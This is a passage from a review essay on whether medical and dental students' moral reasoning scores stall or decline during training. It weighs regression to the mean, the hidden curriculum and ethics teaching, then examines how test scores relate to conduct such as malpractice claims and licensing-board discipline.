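At both Sherbrooke and Zagreb, average scores stayed flat while individual students' scores moved in opposite directions. In Sherbrooke, every student who entered at stage 4 or above had a lower weighted score three years later, while many of those who entered at the lowest stages moved up. In Zagreb, students who began with a postconventional profile later had lower postconventional scores and higher scores for maintaining norms, while students who began with either of the other profiles had higher postconventional scores.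 Both teams concluded that medical school pulls students towards the middle, which would mean that those who arrive with the most principled reasoning lose the most.

Regression to the mean produces the same pattern even when nobody has changed. Some people score high partly by luck, because the considerations that appealed to them that day happened to be postconventional. They will probably not be as lucky the next time, so as a group they score nearer the average, and people with unusually low scores move up for the same reason. If two sittings have the same average and spread, and their scores have a correlation of r, a student's expected distance from the average at the second sitting is r times the distance at the first. If r is 0.7, a group that starts 15 points above the class average will on average be 10.5 points above it at the retest, an apparent loss of 4.5 points.

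The Sherbrooke data are an extreme case. The correlation between first-year and third-year scores was practically zero, at −0.07 for the weighted average and −0.05 for the stage. With no correlation, a student's first score doesn't help predict the second, and the best guess for everybody is the class average. High scorers will then tend to fall and low scorers to rise, which would produce the levelling that the researchers reported even if medical school had no effect. A correlation this low is puzzling for a test of something that supposedly develops slowly. The written interview may have measured these students poorly, or they may really have changed in different directions.

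Students' scores became more spread out in both Sherbrooke and Zagreb, whereas they should become less spread out if medical school pulls everyone towards the middle. In Sherbrooke, the standard deviation grew from 37 to 44 for the weighted score and from 0.45 to 0.57 for the stage. In Zagreb, the standard deviation of postconventional scores, estimated from the confidence intervals, grew from about 11 to 13 or 14 in the two-year group and from about 12 to 13 in the one-year group. Some of this growth may be chance, but neither set of figures suggests that students converged.

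If regression to the mean were the only thing at work, the starting score would account for (1 − r)/2 of the variation in how much people change between two sittings with equal spread and correlation r. That share is 10 per cent for r = 0.8 and 15 per cent for r = 0.7, the two ends of the range that Hren and colleagues give for the test's reliability. In Zagreb, the starting profile accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in postconventional change, 16 per cent for maintaining norms and 19 per cent for personal interest. The last two figures are a little above the calculated range, but correlations are usually lower after a year or two than after a few weeks, and a lower r raises the expected share.

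Hren and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot exclude regression to the mean, but they doubt that it had much influence. They argue that it would have raised personal interest scores at the retest among students who started with a postconventional or maintaining norms profile, since these students had low personal interest scores at first, but their scores stayed level. This argument is unconvincing because personal interest scores in general fell by 2.0 and 3.6 points on average, and a fall of that size could cancel a rise of a few points in the students who started low.

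Even so, some of the high scorers may well have become more deferential to rules, and the test is too noisy to show which ones. Researchers could separate real losses from luck by testing students twice in the first month, using the first result to identify the high scorers and the second as their baseline. The first test would pick out students who were lucky that day, but most of that luck would be gone from their second scores, so a later fall from the baseline would be much harder to attribute to chance.

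### Dental students

The evidence for dentistry is more limited. Bebeau's *The defining issues test and the four component model* reviews research on professional education in general and reports that moral judgment plateaus during professional school unless the school adds some ethics teaching. The recent studies of dental students are loosely consistent with this, but they tested students only once or compared different students, so they cannot show whether any student's score changed.

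*Ethical and moral development* (Nacasato, Bomfim and De-Carli, 2016) compared dental students in different years at the Federal University of Mato Grosso do Sul in Brazil. The original six-story DIT was given to 115 students, and 100 of their forms were valid. The average P scores were 40.3 in the first semester, 39.3 in the third, 36.5 in the fifth and 36.3 in the seventh. Scores were lower in each later group, but the differences were far from statistically significant (p = 0.52). With about 25 students in each group and an ordinary spread of scores, chance alone would often produce a gap of 4 points between two groups.

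The test was also unreliable in this sample, with an internal consistency of 0.41, compared with 0.76 in the 1999 trial of the same version. The students' answers to the different stories were only weakly related, which makes a real difference between the years harder to detect. Nacasato and colleagues conclude that the course had contributed very little to moral development, but their data are also consistent with a moderate rise or fall.

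A larger American study tested dental students only once. Behar-Horenstein and Tolentino (2019), in *Exploring Dental Student Performance in Moral Reasoning Using the Defining Issues Test 2*, gave the DIT-2 to 245 of the 332 students who entered one dental school between 2015 and 2018, all in their first semester. They wanted to establish where students start, and the average P scores were the 34 to 38 mentioned earlier. Retesting the same students at graduation would show directly whether their scores had changed, in a group larger than any of the medical samples tested twice with the DIT.

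*Moral Reasoning and Final-Year Undergraduate Dentistry Students in Australia* reports a survey of 30 of the 66 students who were within a month of finishing at the University of Adelaide in 2024. Their average P score was 37.8 (confidence interval 32.0 to 43.6), about the same as that of the first-year Americans. This is weak evidence that a dental course adds nothing, because most of the Americans already had a degree when they started, while the Australians were finishing their first, at a median age of 23. The Australian study also cites averages of 42.3 to 52.9 from another American dental school that used the original DIT, so the choice of school and test version can make a difference of more than 10 points, apart from any effect of training.

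### No rise, a lower average, or losses for some

The table gives the main results and the number of students each is based on. The scales differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Students | Test | Same people retested? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, 1993 pilot study (20) | Moral Judgment Interview | Yes, over 4 years | Up 18.5 points, not significant |
| Medical, Texas A&M (95) | DIT | Yes, over 4 years | P 47.7 to 56.5 |
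| Medical, Sherbrooke (54) | Moral Judgment Interview | Yes, over 3 years | Stage 3.46 to 3.48; weighted score 348 to 330 |
| Medical, Zagreb (75) | DIT-2 | Yes, over 2 years | P 34.7 to 34.8 |
| Medical, Zagreb (61) | DIT-2 | Yes, over 1 year | P 35.2 to 37.6 |
| Medical, Zagreb (707) | DIT-2 | No | Peak in third year |
| Medical, Tennessee (165) | Short DIT | No | P 41.5 in years 1–3, 45.1 in year 4, not significant |
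| Medical, Halle (288) | Moral Competence Test | Yes, over 1 year | C 34.7 to 33.4 and 29.8 to 27.8, no significance test |
| Medical, Prague and Olomouc (657) | Moral Competence Test | No | C 29.4 in year 1, 21.9 in year 5 |
| Medical, southeastern Brazil (139) | Extended Moral Competence Test | No | C 15.7, 11.8 and 11.0 from first to last |
| Dental, Mato Grosso do Sul (100) | DIT | No | P 40.3, 39.3, 36.5 and 36.3, not significant |
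| Dental, US entrants (245) | DIT-2 | No | P 34 to 38, first semester only |
| Dental, Adelaide (30) | DIT-2 | No | P 37.8, final year only |

There is reasonable evidence that medical students' scores often fail to rise the way scores do at college. This evidence comes mainly from the two-year group in Zagreb and Lind's comparison with students in other fields, because most of the other studies that found no rise were too small to rule one out. The Texas students gained almost 9 points, so the pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

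The evidence that average scores fall is weaker and depends on the test. Neither of the two medical schools that retested students with the DIT found a lower average P score at the end. Interview scores fell slightly at one school. Senior students scored lower than beginners on the Moral Competence Test in both the Czech and Brazilian comparisons, but the Halle figures suggest that comparing year groups can exaggerate the loss.

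Some individual students got lower scores the second time, as some people do on any retest. There is not yet good evidence that medical school specifically lowers the scores of the students who start highest. The data on dental students are compatible with a plateau but do not support the claim that their scores fall.

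## Does training cause the stall, and can teaching raise scores?

Researchers who find flat or falling scores often blame the hidden curriculum, which is what trainees learn from the example, hierarchy and routines of a workplace rather than from formal teaching. The Sherbrooke researchers asked whether a hidden curriculum was holding their students back. Hren and colleagues went further and claimed to have demonstrated a "direct causative relationship" between clinical teaching and regression in Zagreb. Neither team measured anything about the workplace, so their case depends on whether the timing and direction of the score changes fit this explanation.

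### What students learn outside the classroom

Hafferty and Franks (1994) wrote *The hidden curriculum, ethics teaching, and the structure of medical education* in response to calls for more ethics classes. They argued that medical school shapes students' character all the time, mostly outside the ethics class. Many doctors believed instead that a school could teach ethical concepts and some reasoning skill but could not shape character. Hafferty and Franks described all of medical education as moral training, with formal ethics only a small part of it. Hafferty later argued in *Beyond curriculum reform* that reformers should treat a medical school as a "learning environment" instead of only rewriting its courses.

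Hidden curricula can teach good lessons as well as bad ones. *Hidden Curricula, Ethics, and Professionalism* (Lehmann, 2018), a position paper of the American College of Physicians, says that good role models reinforce what students hear in lectures and bad ones contradict it. If that is right, scores should fall in some hospitals and rise in others.

Hren and colleagues describe how the bad lessons might work. Students arrive as idealists but start at the bottom of a rigid hierarchy, where they need the approval of people whose values may differ from theirs. Their dilemmas are rarely the ones in the textbook. They have to decide, for example, whether to practise a procedure on a patient for the experience, or what to do when they disagree with a superior, and they usually have nobody to discuss it with. The easiest solution is to follow the team's rules, stated or unstated. Students who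 see their teachers act against what they teach may also become cynical about ethics in general.

In one survey, nearly half of students reported pressure to act unethically. In another, of 665 third- and fourth-year students, 62 per cent felt that their ethical principles had been seriously eroded or had disappeared. But students can go along with something while still believing it is wrong. In Rest's four component model, that is a failure of motivation or character, and the student might rank the considerations on the DIT exactly as before. A hospital could therefore seriously worsen students' conduct without changing their scores.

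### Do scores fall when students enter the clinic?

If the pressure of hospital work lowers scores, they should fall after students start working in hospitals. In Zagreb, students take one clinical course in the third year, and all their teaching is clinical from the fourth year on. Hren and colleagues tested everyone in the autumn, so the students they retested after one year had just started the third year, and those they retested after two years had just started the fourth. Neither group had spent more than a few weeks in full clinical teaching.

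In both groups, students who began with a postconventional profile had lower postconventional scores at the retest, and the pattern of change did not differ between the groups (p = 0.69). The most serious problem with the Zagreb team's causal claim is that the decline had already appeared at the start of the third year, so the clinical teaching that came later cannot have caused it.

The direction of change doesn't fit well either. If students learn to survive by obeying the hierarchy, maintaining norms scores should be higher in the later years, but they did not differ by year when the team tested students from all six years at once. Personal interest scores were higher in the sixth year than in the fourth, so something may have happened during the clinical years. But first- and second-years, who had no clinical teaching, also scored higher on personal interest than fourth-years.

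Results from other schools give the explanation little more support. The Texas students' scores kept rising slowly through their clinical years. In southeastern Brazil, most of the difference between year groups had appeared long before the final-year internships. German medical courses become mainly clinical after two years, but scores in Halle fell by about the same small amount before and after that point.

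None of this rules out an effect of the hidden curriculum, since students could start learning some of its lessons in lectures on the first day. But if it could lower scores at any point in the course, its effect is hard to test with average scores alone. Comparing students of the same year who start clinical work at different times, or who train in hospitals with better and worse role models, would be more informative.

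### Levelling without a cause

Regression to the mean could account for the levelling that the Sherbrooke and Zagreb teams reported, and the Sherbrooke figures are complete enough to calculate how large the effect should be. The best prediction of a student's second score is

predicted second score = M₂ + r × (SD₂ ÷ SD₁) × (first score − M₁)

where M₁ and M₂ are the class averages at the two sittings, SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In Sherbrooke the averages were 348 and 330, the standard deviations 36.6 and 44.0, and the correlation −0.07.

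For a student who started one standard deviation above the average, at about 385, the formula gives 330 − 0.07 × 44.0, or about 327, a loss of 58 points. For a student who started one standard deviation below, at about 311, it gives 333, a gain of 22 points. The low correlation alone produces this pattern.

Every student who entered at stage 4 or above later had a lower weighted score, but the same arithmetic makes this less alarming. Stage 4 corresponds to a weighted score of 400. If scores follow a normal curve, a student who started there had about a 95 per cent chance of scoring lower the second time.

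Regression to the mean does not explain why the class average fell by 18 points, because the formula takes both averages as given. The seven students who dropped by more than half a stage lost about 780 points between them, roughly four fifths of the group's net loss. The other 47 lost only about 4 points each on average. This comparison is a little unfair, because leaving out the people who fell furthest improves any group's average, and the 39 students counted as unchanged also lost points.

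With 54 students, the true correlation could be as high as 0.2 but is unlikely to be much higher. A noisy test can still detect a change in a group's average. But if the written interview was as noisy as the correlation suggests, a small change in how fully students wrote or how coders read their answers could also account for 18 points.

Similar results have turned up over periods too short for much moral development. Delgado-Marroquín, Altisent and colleagues (2014), in *Análisis de la maduración del juicio moral en el proceso de aprendizaje*, gave Lind's Moral Competence Test to medical students in Zaragoza and Doha before and after a bioethics course. The course lasted about four months in Zaragoza and a few weeks or months in Doha. The average score hardly changed, and the first and second scores were not correlated. The researchers took the steady average as a sign that the test is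 reliable, but an average can stay the same even when the individual scores are mostly noise.

Friedrich and colleagues (2017), in *Principle-based structured case discussions*, compared two ways of discussing cases in a German ethics class. In both, students with below-average C-scores improved and students with above-average C-scores got worse. The Sherbrooke and Zagreb researchers attributed the same levelling to years of medical training, but here it appeared over a single class.

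An exact calculation is impossible for Zagreb because Hren and colleagues do not give the correlation between the two sittings. In the group retested after two years, the average was about 35 both times and the standard deviation rose from about 11 to about 13.5. If the correlation was 0.5, a student who started at 46 would be predicted to score about 42 the second time, and one who started at 24 would be predicted to score about 28. The formula predicts a fall in postconventional scores only for students with a postconventional profile, and only their scores fell. The fall also came too early to be an effect of full clinical teaching, so chance explains it better than the hidden curriculum does.

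### Dropout, effort and selection

Regression to the mean explains why high scorers fall, but not why the average fails to rise. Some of the other possible reasons also have to do with the studies rather than the students.

One possible explanation is dropout. The Sherbrooke study lost 38 of its 92 students, but most of them had taken part and were excluded because their answers were incomplete. The students who remained were probably more conscientious, so losing the others seems unlikely to have lowered the average.

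Low effort at the second sitting is more plausible, at least for the interview. Students had up to 75 minutes of work, writing answers to six questions on each of three dilemmas. A busy third-year student might write one line where they once wrote a paragraph, leaving the coders less to score. Low effort cannot explain much on the DIT. If the chance score of the DIT-2 is close to the 29 of the original test, half of the Zagreb students would have had to answer at random to hide a gain from 35 to 41, and the scoring checks would have caught many of them.

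Medical schools also select their students, and people who start high may have less room to improve. In Lind's German data, medical students began with an average C-score of 46, compared with 41 for students in other fields. Lind rejected this explanation, and the results from Texas and Brazil also count against it. The Texas students started higher than most and still gained, while the Brazilian students started very low and the later year groups scored even lower.

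Generational change cannot explain the lower scores of senior students either. Bebeau (2008) reports in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism* that the average DIT scores of entering dental students at a Midwestern university fell over the years, while their personal interest scores rose. If each new class starts lower than the last, seniors should score higher than first-years tested in the same year, but in Prague and Olomouc they scored lower.

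### The doctor's dilemma

Some of the decline on the Moral Competence Test might come from the way it combines its dilemmas. Suppose a student rates arguments consistently within the workers' dilemma and within the doctor's dilemma, but uses different standards in the two. The student would get a high C-score on each dilemma alone but a lower score on the two combined, because some of the variation in the combined ratings comes from the change of standards between dilemmas.

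Researchers call this moral segmentation, which by one rule of thumb means a difference of at least 8 points between scores on the dilemmas. Hegazi and Wilson, who studied it in medical students, suggested that training changes how students judge medical dilemmas specifically. For example, a student might come to base their views about assisted dying on law, professional codes and experience with dying patients, but still reason as well as before about everything else.

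The Brazilian students easily fit the definition, averaging 38.2 on the workers' dilemma, 33.3 on the judge's and only 21.5 on the doctor's. First-year students showed the same gap when they took the test at their inaugural class, before any teaching, so medical training cannot have caused it. The Brazilian researchers suggest religion and culture as possible reasons, and note that the gap is well known in Latin America.

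The Czech data are a better test of whether segmentation grows during training. Fifth-years trailed first-years by somewhat more on the doctor's dilemma (standardized effect −0.19) than on the workers' dilemma (−0.11), but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Segmentation may have contributed to the fifth-years' lower overall score, but it cannot explain why they also did worse on the workers' dilemma.

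### Too little teaching?

Scores may also stall because medical school lacks whatever raises them at college, not because anything pushes them down. Liberal arts students spend much of their time weighing arguments about society, while medical students spend much of theirs learning large numbers of facts. The Czech researchers suspect that medicine also teaches students to look for a single correct solution.

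Veterinary schools offer a partial comparison. *Further Exploration of the Relationship between Veterinary Medical Education and Moral Development* followed up a pilot study of 20 students that had found a similar lack of growth. Fewer veterinary schools than medical schools offer ethics courses, and the researchers thought this might partly explain the lack of growth. Dental schools teach ethics but give it little time. Lantz, Bebeau and Zarkowski (2011), in *The Status of Ethics Teaching and Learning in U.S. Dental Schools*, surveyed all 56 schools with a full set of classes in 2008. Forty-five had a separate ethics course, which averaged 26.5 hours, about 0.5 per cent of total teaching time.

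If a lack of teaching causes the stall, adding teaching should raise scores. Researchers have tested this more directly than they have tested the hidden curriculum.

### Courses that raised scores

*The effect of teaching medical ethics on medical students' moral reasoning* (Self, Wolinsky and Baldwin, 1989) compared medical students who learned ethics from lectures, those who learned it by discussing cases, and a control group that took no ethics course. Moral reasoning scores rose more in both taught groups than in the control group (p ≤ 0.004 for lectures and p ≤ 0.0001 for cases). Age, sex, college grades and admission test scores were unrelated to how much a student's score changed.

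The study gives less clear evidence on how to teach. Students who discussed cases finished ahead of those who attended lectures, but the lead was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the students' first scores (p ≤ 0.18). Three years later, in *Evaluation of teaching medical ethics by an assessment of moral reasoning* (1992), the same researchers again found that students who took an ethics course scored higher than an untaught control group. Without a control group, a rise in scores could simply be the growth that young adults show anyway. The Texas study had no control group, although its students gained much faster during their ethics course than college students usually do.

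The best-known ethics programme in dentistry is at the University of Minnesota. In *Teaching ethics in dentistry*, Bebeau describes designing the curriculum together with tests of the abilities it was meant to develop. New students write about what it means to be a dentist and discuss what society expects of a profession. They read about exemplary dentists and meet others who have been in trouble with the licensing board. She reports that students' DIT profiles changed between entry and graduation, and attributes the change to this teaching.

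She also describes students who did not receive the full curriculum. Their DIT scores at the end were back at the level of entering students, and a few were lower. They did worse on a test of reasoning about dental cases as well. These students presumably trained in much the same clinics as those who gained, and a harmful workplace would have affected both groups, so the teaching seems to explain the difference.

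However, nobody assigned students to the shorter version at random, and the students who took it may have differed from the rest in other ways, particularly since entering classes were scoring lower over time. Bebeau was also judging her own programme, and she directed the centre that ran the DIT.

She gives another reason to be cautious about the stall. Students may learn a lot about confidentiality or consent without changing how they rank considerations about a famine. If so, they appear not to grow partly because the test doesn't measure what professional schools teach. An Intermediate Concepts Measure would be more likely to detect that learning.

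### Courses that made no difference

The results on the Moral Competence Test are mostly disappointing. In the Czech study, first-year students took a course of ten 45-minute class hours built around difficult real medical cases. Teachers used several methods, including problem-based learning, in which students face a case without preparation, and storytelling, in which trained actors narrate a case so that students consider everyone involved. The average C-score went from 28.6 before the course to 27.2 after it (p = 0.25). More than 400 students took the test each time, so these figures are hard to reconcile with an average gain of even 2 points.

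Students enjoyed the course, but it had no effect on their scores. The researchers suggest several reasons. Czech students tend to say little in class, and many see ethics as a humanities subject of little use to a doctor. The course was also short. Hren and colleagues recommend at least 20 hours of case discussion early in the degree, but the Czech students had seven and a half hours of teaching in all.

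Length can't be the only reason, because the course in Zaragoza ran for about four months and had no measurable effect on scores either. Among the 122 students in Zaragoza and Doha with usable answers from before and after the course, C-scores rose by an average of 0.8 points, give or take about 2 points. Their opinions changed much more. Agreement with the doctor who gave a dying patient a fatal dose fell from 71.5 to 56.5 per cent, and agreement with the workers' break-in fell from 70 to 56 per cent. Delgado-Marroquín and colleagues suggest that the course may still have helped by slowing a decline that would otherwise have happened, but this can't be checked because there was no control group.

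In the German pilot, students who used a structured method based on ethical principles gained 3.0 points more than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Friedrich and colleagues call the effect relevant and ask for larger, fully randomized studies.

A few programmes have done better. Nowak and colleagues reported a rise of 6.4 points among 115 Polish healthcare students, who worked with simulated patients, took responsibility for decisions and reflected on them with a teacher. In Lind's Konstanz Method of Dilemma Discussion, students argue about a semi-realistic dilemma and have to keep listening when emotions are strong. Serodio, Kopelman and Bataglia (2016), in *The promotion of medical students' moral development*, added this method to a bioethics course in Brazil and reported higher moral competence than after the traditional course. A randomized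 study of health students in Thailand also found gains.

Lind's method trains people to take an opponent's arguments seriously, which is almost exactly what the C-score rewards. That may be worth teaching, but a higher C-score after this training is weaker evidence of better moral reasoning in general than a higher C-score after an ordinary ethics course would be.

Recent reviews do not settle which teaching works best. *Integrating the Teaching and Assessment of Moral Reasoning into Undergraduate Medical Education* (2024) states that students' reasoning has regressed despite ethics teaching, attributes this to the hidden curriculum of clinical placements, and notes that too few analyses compare several interventions and tests. In *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years*, Yin, Wei and Zheng (2026) reviewed 145 studies published since 2015, but sorted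 them by theme and did not pool effects on test scores. They say the field lacks consistent topics and assessment standards, which would make pooling difficult.

### Do the gains last?

Most of these studies tested students at the end of a course and not again. The main exception is the Texas study, in which students still had the gain from their first-semester course at the end of the fourth year. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one school, and the study had no comparison group of untaught students, so how much of the final score was still due to the course is unknown.

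In Zaragoza, Delgado-Marroquín and colleagues also tested doctors in their first year of specialist training. Those who had taken the bioethics course as students averaged 10.5 on the C-score, compared with 8.1 for those who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and only 25 of the doctors had not taken the course. The Minnesota gains lasted until graduation, but students there had ethics teaching throughout the degree, so they had little time to forget it.

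### Learning the language of the test

Because people taking the DIT only have to recognize good considerations, an ethics course could raise scores just by making those considerations familiar. A student who has spent a term on rights, consent and fair procedures may rank them highly because they sound like the right answer in an ethics class.

In some years, up to 30 per cent of Bebeau's class complained on anonymous forms that the course imposed her values, or that they had to "regurgitate" her views in an exam. The complaints were about an essay on what society and the profession expect of dentists, not about the DIT. Still, students who feel they must repeat their teacher's opinions in one ethics assessment may do the same on the DIT.

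Some evidence points to a deeper change. The dental students whose results helped inspire the N2 score also became more inclined to reject simplistic considerations, which takes more than learning a few phrases. Among 730 Minnesota dental students from nine classes, those with the most postconventional profile also did best on the test of dental cases. However, the scoring key for those cases comes from experts, and the course teaches students to think like such experts, so a student could do well on both tests by learning only the expected answers.

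The low scores of students who missed part of the Minnesota curriculum are equally ambiguous. These students may have lacked the practice that improves moral reasoning, or just heard the language of the test less often. Interviewing students a year or more after a course, with coders who don't know who took it, would help separate these explanations because students would have to produce the arguments themselves.

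## Do people with higher scores behave better?

A flat DIT score matters, and a course that raises it is worth paying for, only if the score has some connection with conduct. Research since 1972 supports a connection, but a weaker one than Kohlberg confidently described that year. He wrote that principled people cheat much less than others and are much more likely to resist an authority who presses them to inflict pain.

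### Behaviour in general

The first large review was Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), which covered studies of delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behaviour. Blasi concluded that the studies seemed on the whole to support a link between reasoning and action, but with qualifications in each area. In 10 of 15 studies of delinquency, for example, delinquent adolescents reasoned at a lower stage than other adolescents. This count doesn't show how large the differences were.

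In 1986, Stephen Thoma, Rest and Robert Barnett reviewed studies that used the DIT, and Rest's group later summarised the result as 32 significant relationships out of 47 measures of behaviour. If scores were unrelated to behaviour, about two or three of the 47 would have been significant by chance. So there is probably some relationship, although several measures taken from the same people are not independent evidence.

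*Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior* (Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo, 2015) is the best source on the size of the relationship. It added later studies to Blasi's, for a total of 151 studies spanning 71 years. The correlation between moral development and behaviour was a little above 0.20 for altruism, resistance to conformity and real-life behaviour, and lower for honesty. It did not vary with age, sex or research method. The studies used various tests of moral development, so these figures do not describe the DIT alone.

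A correlation of 0.20 means that moral reasoning accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in behaviour. About 56 of every 100 people in the upper half for reasoning would also be in the upper half for conduct, assuming both follow a normal curve, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo call the effect medium rather than low, and conclude that promoting moral reasoning is a sound way to overcome immorality. The correlation alone cannot support that conclusion, because people who reason better may behave slightly better for some other reason, in which case teaching them to reason would not change their behaviour. The trials of ethics courses could have tested this, but they measured students' scores afterwards and not their conduct.

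The low figure for honesty is surprising, since cheating was Kohlberg's own example. One likely reason is that people can be honest without principled reasoning. Someone who thinks mainly in terms of rules has a good reason not to cheat, and someone who thinks in terms of personal interest may be afraid of getting caught. Both might be as honest in an exam as a postconventional thinker, even though the DIT would distinguish them from one.

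Correlations are larger in comparisons of young offenders with other young people. Across 72 studies of people aged 11 to 20, the correlation between moral reasoning and delinquency was about −0.34. But offenders tend to have had less schooling, and scores rise with education, so schooling may explain part of this gap. Comparing offenders with each other removes some of the difference in schooling. *Moral Development and Recidivism* (Van Vugt, Gibbs and colleagues, 2011) combined 19 studies of 15,992 offenders and found that those with more mature moral thinking reoffended less. The correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.11 for moral emotion.

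Psychopathy is only weakly related to how people perform on moral tasks, although people usually assume that psychopaths have no grasp of morality. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with abnormal performance on moral decision tasks and 0.10 with abnormal performance on moral reasoning tasks. Evidently a person can be quite callous and still reason about dilemmas much as other people do.

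Other psychological measures predict behaviour no better than moral reasoning does. Moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self, correlates with behaviour at 0.22 across 111 studies. The correlation is higher in studies where people report their own behaviour.

### Residents' ratings and surgeons' lawsuits

Researchers can rarely observe how doctors behave when unsupervised, so they have used supervisors' ratings and malpractice claims instead. *Moral Judgment as a Predictor of Clinical Performance* (Sheehan, 1979) reported on 350 residents (doctors in specialist training) at seven institutions over four years. The residents took Kohlberg's interview and the DIT, and faculty rated their clinical performance. Scores and ratings were highly correlated among the paediatric residents. The internal medicine and family medicine groups were much smaller, and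 none of their correlations was statistically significant.

Sheehan called the moral reasoning scores a measure of "integrity", which assumes the connection the study set out to test. He also described the evidence as indirect and listed the sampling and the use of adjusted ratings among its limitations. American and foreign residents in paediatrics also differed significantly, which complicates the result. If 30 per cent of a group trained abroad and averaged one standard deviation below the others on both the test and the ratings, perhaps because of their English, the correlation for the whole group would be about 0.17 even if scores and ratings were unrelated within each subgroup.

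Ratings may also reward residents for being articulate. A resident who can explain a decision in terms of a patient's rights will probably impress a supervisor, and will also recognize the postconventional items on the DIT. But the supervisor often doesn't see how the resident treats the patient afterwards. Ratings also depend on the setting. In one group of paediatric residents, those who knew more medicine got better ratings on inpatient wards, but not in intensive care or outpatient clinics.

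Interviewers hardly prefer high scorers, though they should if articulacy explained everything. *Beyond cognitive measures* covers 596 new students at the University of Illinois, whom interviewers had rated for professionalism, motivation and other qualities. The correlation between these ratings and P scores was 0.07. With CASPer, a test in which applicants write what they would do in difficult situations, it was 0.06. But all of these students had interviewed well enough to get in, so the figures may underestimate the relationship among applicants in general.

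The evidence on lawsuits comes from two related studies, both discussed in *Surgeon characteristics and medical malpractice* (Bal and Brenner, 2008). Baldwin, Self and colleagues published a pilot study in 1996 in which orthopaedic surgeons with few malpractice claims gave more principled responses on a moral reasoning test than those with many. A year later, Adamson, Baldwin and colleagues published a larger study of 427 doctors, including 48 orthopaedic surgeons and 115 obstetrician-gynaecologists. All belonged to a Californian liability-protection trust or had lost their membership because of excessive claims. Among the orthopaedic surgeons who completed the moral reasoning survey, high scores correlated strongly with low claims.

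The relationship looks strong partly because the researchers left out doctors with a moderate number of claims, so that differences between the two extremes would stand out. This is a sensible way to look for a difference, but it exaggerates the correlation. If the correlation among all surgeons were 0.20, it would be about 0.27 in a sample of only the quarter with the most claims and the quarter with the fewest.

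The surgeons with few claims differed from the rest in other ways. They were more likely to have completed a fellowship, to teach, to hold board certification, to have trained in the United States and to work in a group practice. Surgeons who had a religious affiliation or employed a registered nurse also had fewer claims. Any of these factors might reduce lawsuits without making a surgeon more ethical, and a sample of only 48 orthopaedic surgeons makes their effects hard to separate from that of moral reasoning.

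Bal and Brenner consider several ways moral reasoning might prevent lawsuits. A surgeon with better moral reasoning might perform fewer unnecessary operations for money, respond faster in emergencies or involve patients more in decisions. They also point out that surgeons may attract patients who share their values and are slower to sue them, in which case a low number of claims would partly reflect who the patients are.

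Even setting aside patients' values, malpractice claims are a poor measure of wrongdoing. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records from New York State, found that fewer than 2 per cent of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Many other patients sued even though reviewers found no negligence. An honest surgeon who communicates badly may therefore have a worse claims record than a careless surgeon whom patients like.

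### Dentists in trouble with the licensing board

A licensing board investigates before it disciplines anyone, so its decisions are better evidence of misconduct than lawsuits are. In 1991 the Minnesota Board of Dentistry began sending some of the dentists it disciplined to Bebeau for an individual ethics course. She first tests each dentist for at least four hours to find out which of Rest's four components needs work (Bebeau, 2009).

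| Component | Measure | What the dentist does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test | Listens to four recorded dramas and replies aloud to the patient. The scorer checks whether the dentist noticed the moral problem and a duty to act |
| Judgment | DIT | Rates and ranks considerations in general dilemmas |
| Judgment | Dental Ethical Reasoning and Judgment Test | Picks the best and worst actions and reasons in five dental cases, for comparison with experts' choices |
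| Motivation | Role Concept Essay | Describes what the profession expects of its members. The scorer looks for six obligations |
| Motivation | Professional Role Orientation Inventory | Answers 40 items on professional and personal values |
| Character | The recorded replies from the sensitivity test | Nothing further. The scorer judges how well the replies would work in practice |

The last row is narrower than Rest's idea of character, which also includes courage and persistence. Bebeau assesses whether a dentist can solve the problem and talk to the patient effectively. Someone who realizes that a patient needs sympathy but expresses it clumsily would score well on sensitivity but badly on this measure.

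Bebeau tested 41 professionals between 1991 and 2005. Two did well enough on all five measures that she excused them from the course, and 38 completed it. A common weakness was in motivation. Many of the dentists could not accurately describe what their profession expected of them, such as monitoring their own practice and that of colleagues. Bebeau contrasts them with dentists known for exceptional service, who could explain these obligations clearly. The recorded conversations also revealed many problems in putting decisions into practice. For dentists with weak moral reasoning, the course covered basic ethical theory and practice in building arguments. As a group, the dentists scored higher after the course on the DIT and on the measures of sensitivity and professional role.

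These results suggest that the DIT alone would have missed much of what was wrong. The offences are consistent with this. Forty-five per cent of the cases were for insurance fraud, poor records, complaints about competence or letting assistants do work reserved for dentists. Most people who commit insurance fraud know it is wrong. The board also sees dentists who know the rules on infection control and don't follow them.

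A person tested on five measures has several chances to do poorly, so the two exemptions do not establish that a deficit in at least one component lay behind the misconduct of nearly all the others. If 30 per cent of ordinary dentists did poorly on each measure, and results on the five measures were unrelated, 83 per cent would do poorly on at least one. The comparison group for sensitivity also set a high standard, because it consisted of final-year students who had just been through an ethics curriculum. Bebeau scored the recordings herself, knowing that the board had disciplined the people she was listening to.

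The board does not send Bebeau everyone who misbehaves. Cases involving addiction, mental illness, poor impulse control or sexual misconduct go first to other professionals, because she is not a clinical psychologist. Some of these people have had to take ethics instruction after successful treatment. This screening probably excludes many of the cases in which reasoning matters least, so a representative sample of disciplined dentists might show an even weaker connection with DIT scores.

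About 6 per cent of those who passed Bebeau's course later got into trouble with the board again. Without a comparison group of dentists who didn't take the course, this figure can't show whether improving the dentists' scores improved their conduct. ProBE, a weekend programme for health professionals that does not measure moral reasoning before or after, has only three known reoffenders among some 700 participants. The two rates can't show which programme is better, because ProBE takes people from many boards and professions and may not be told of every new offence. But ProBE's result does show how little can be inferred from a low rate of repeat offences.

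### Cheating, false records and past conduct

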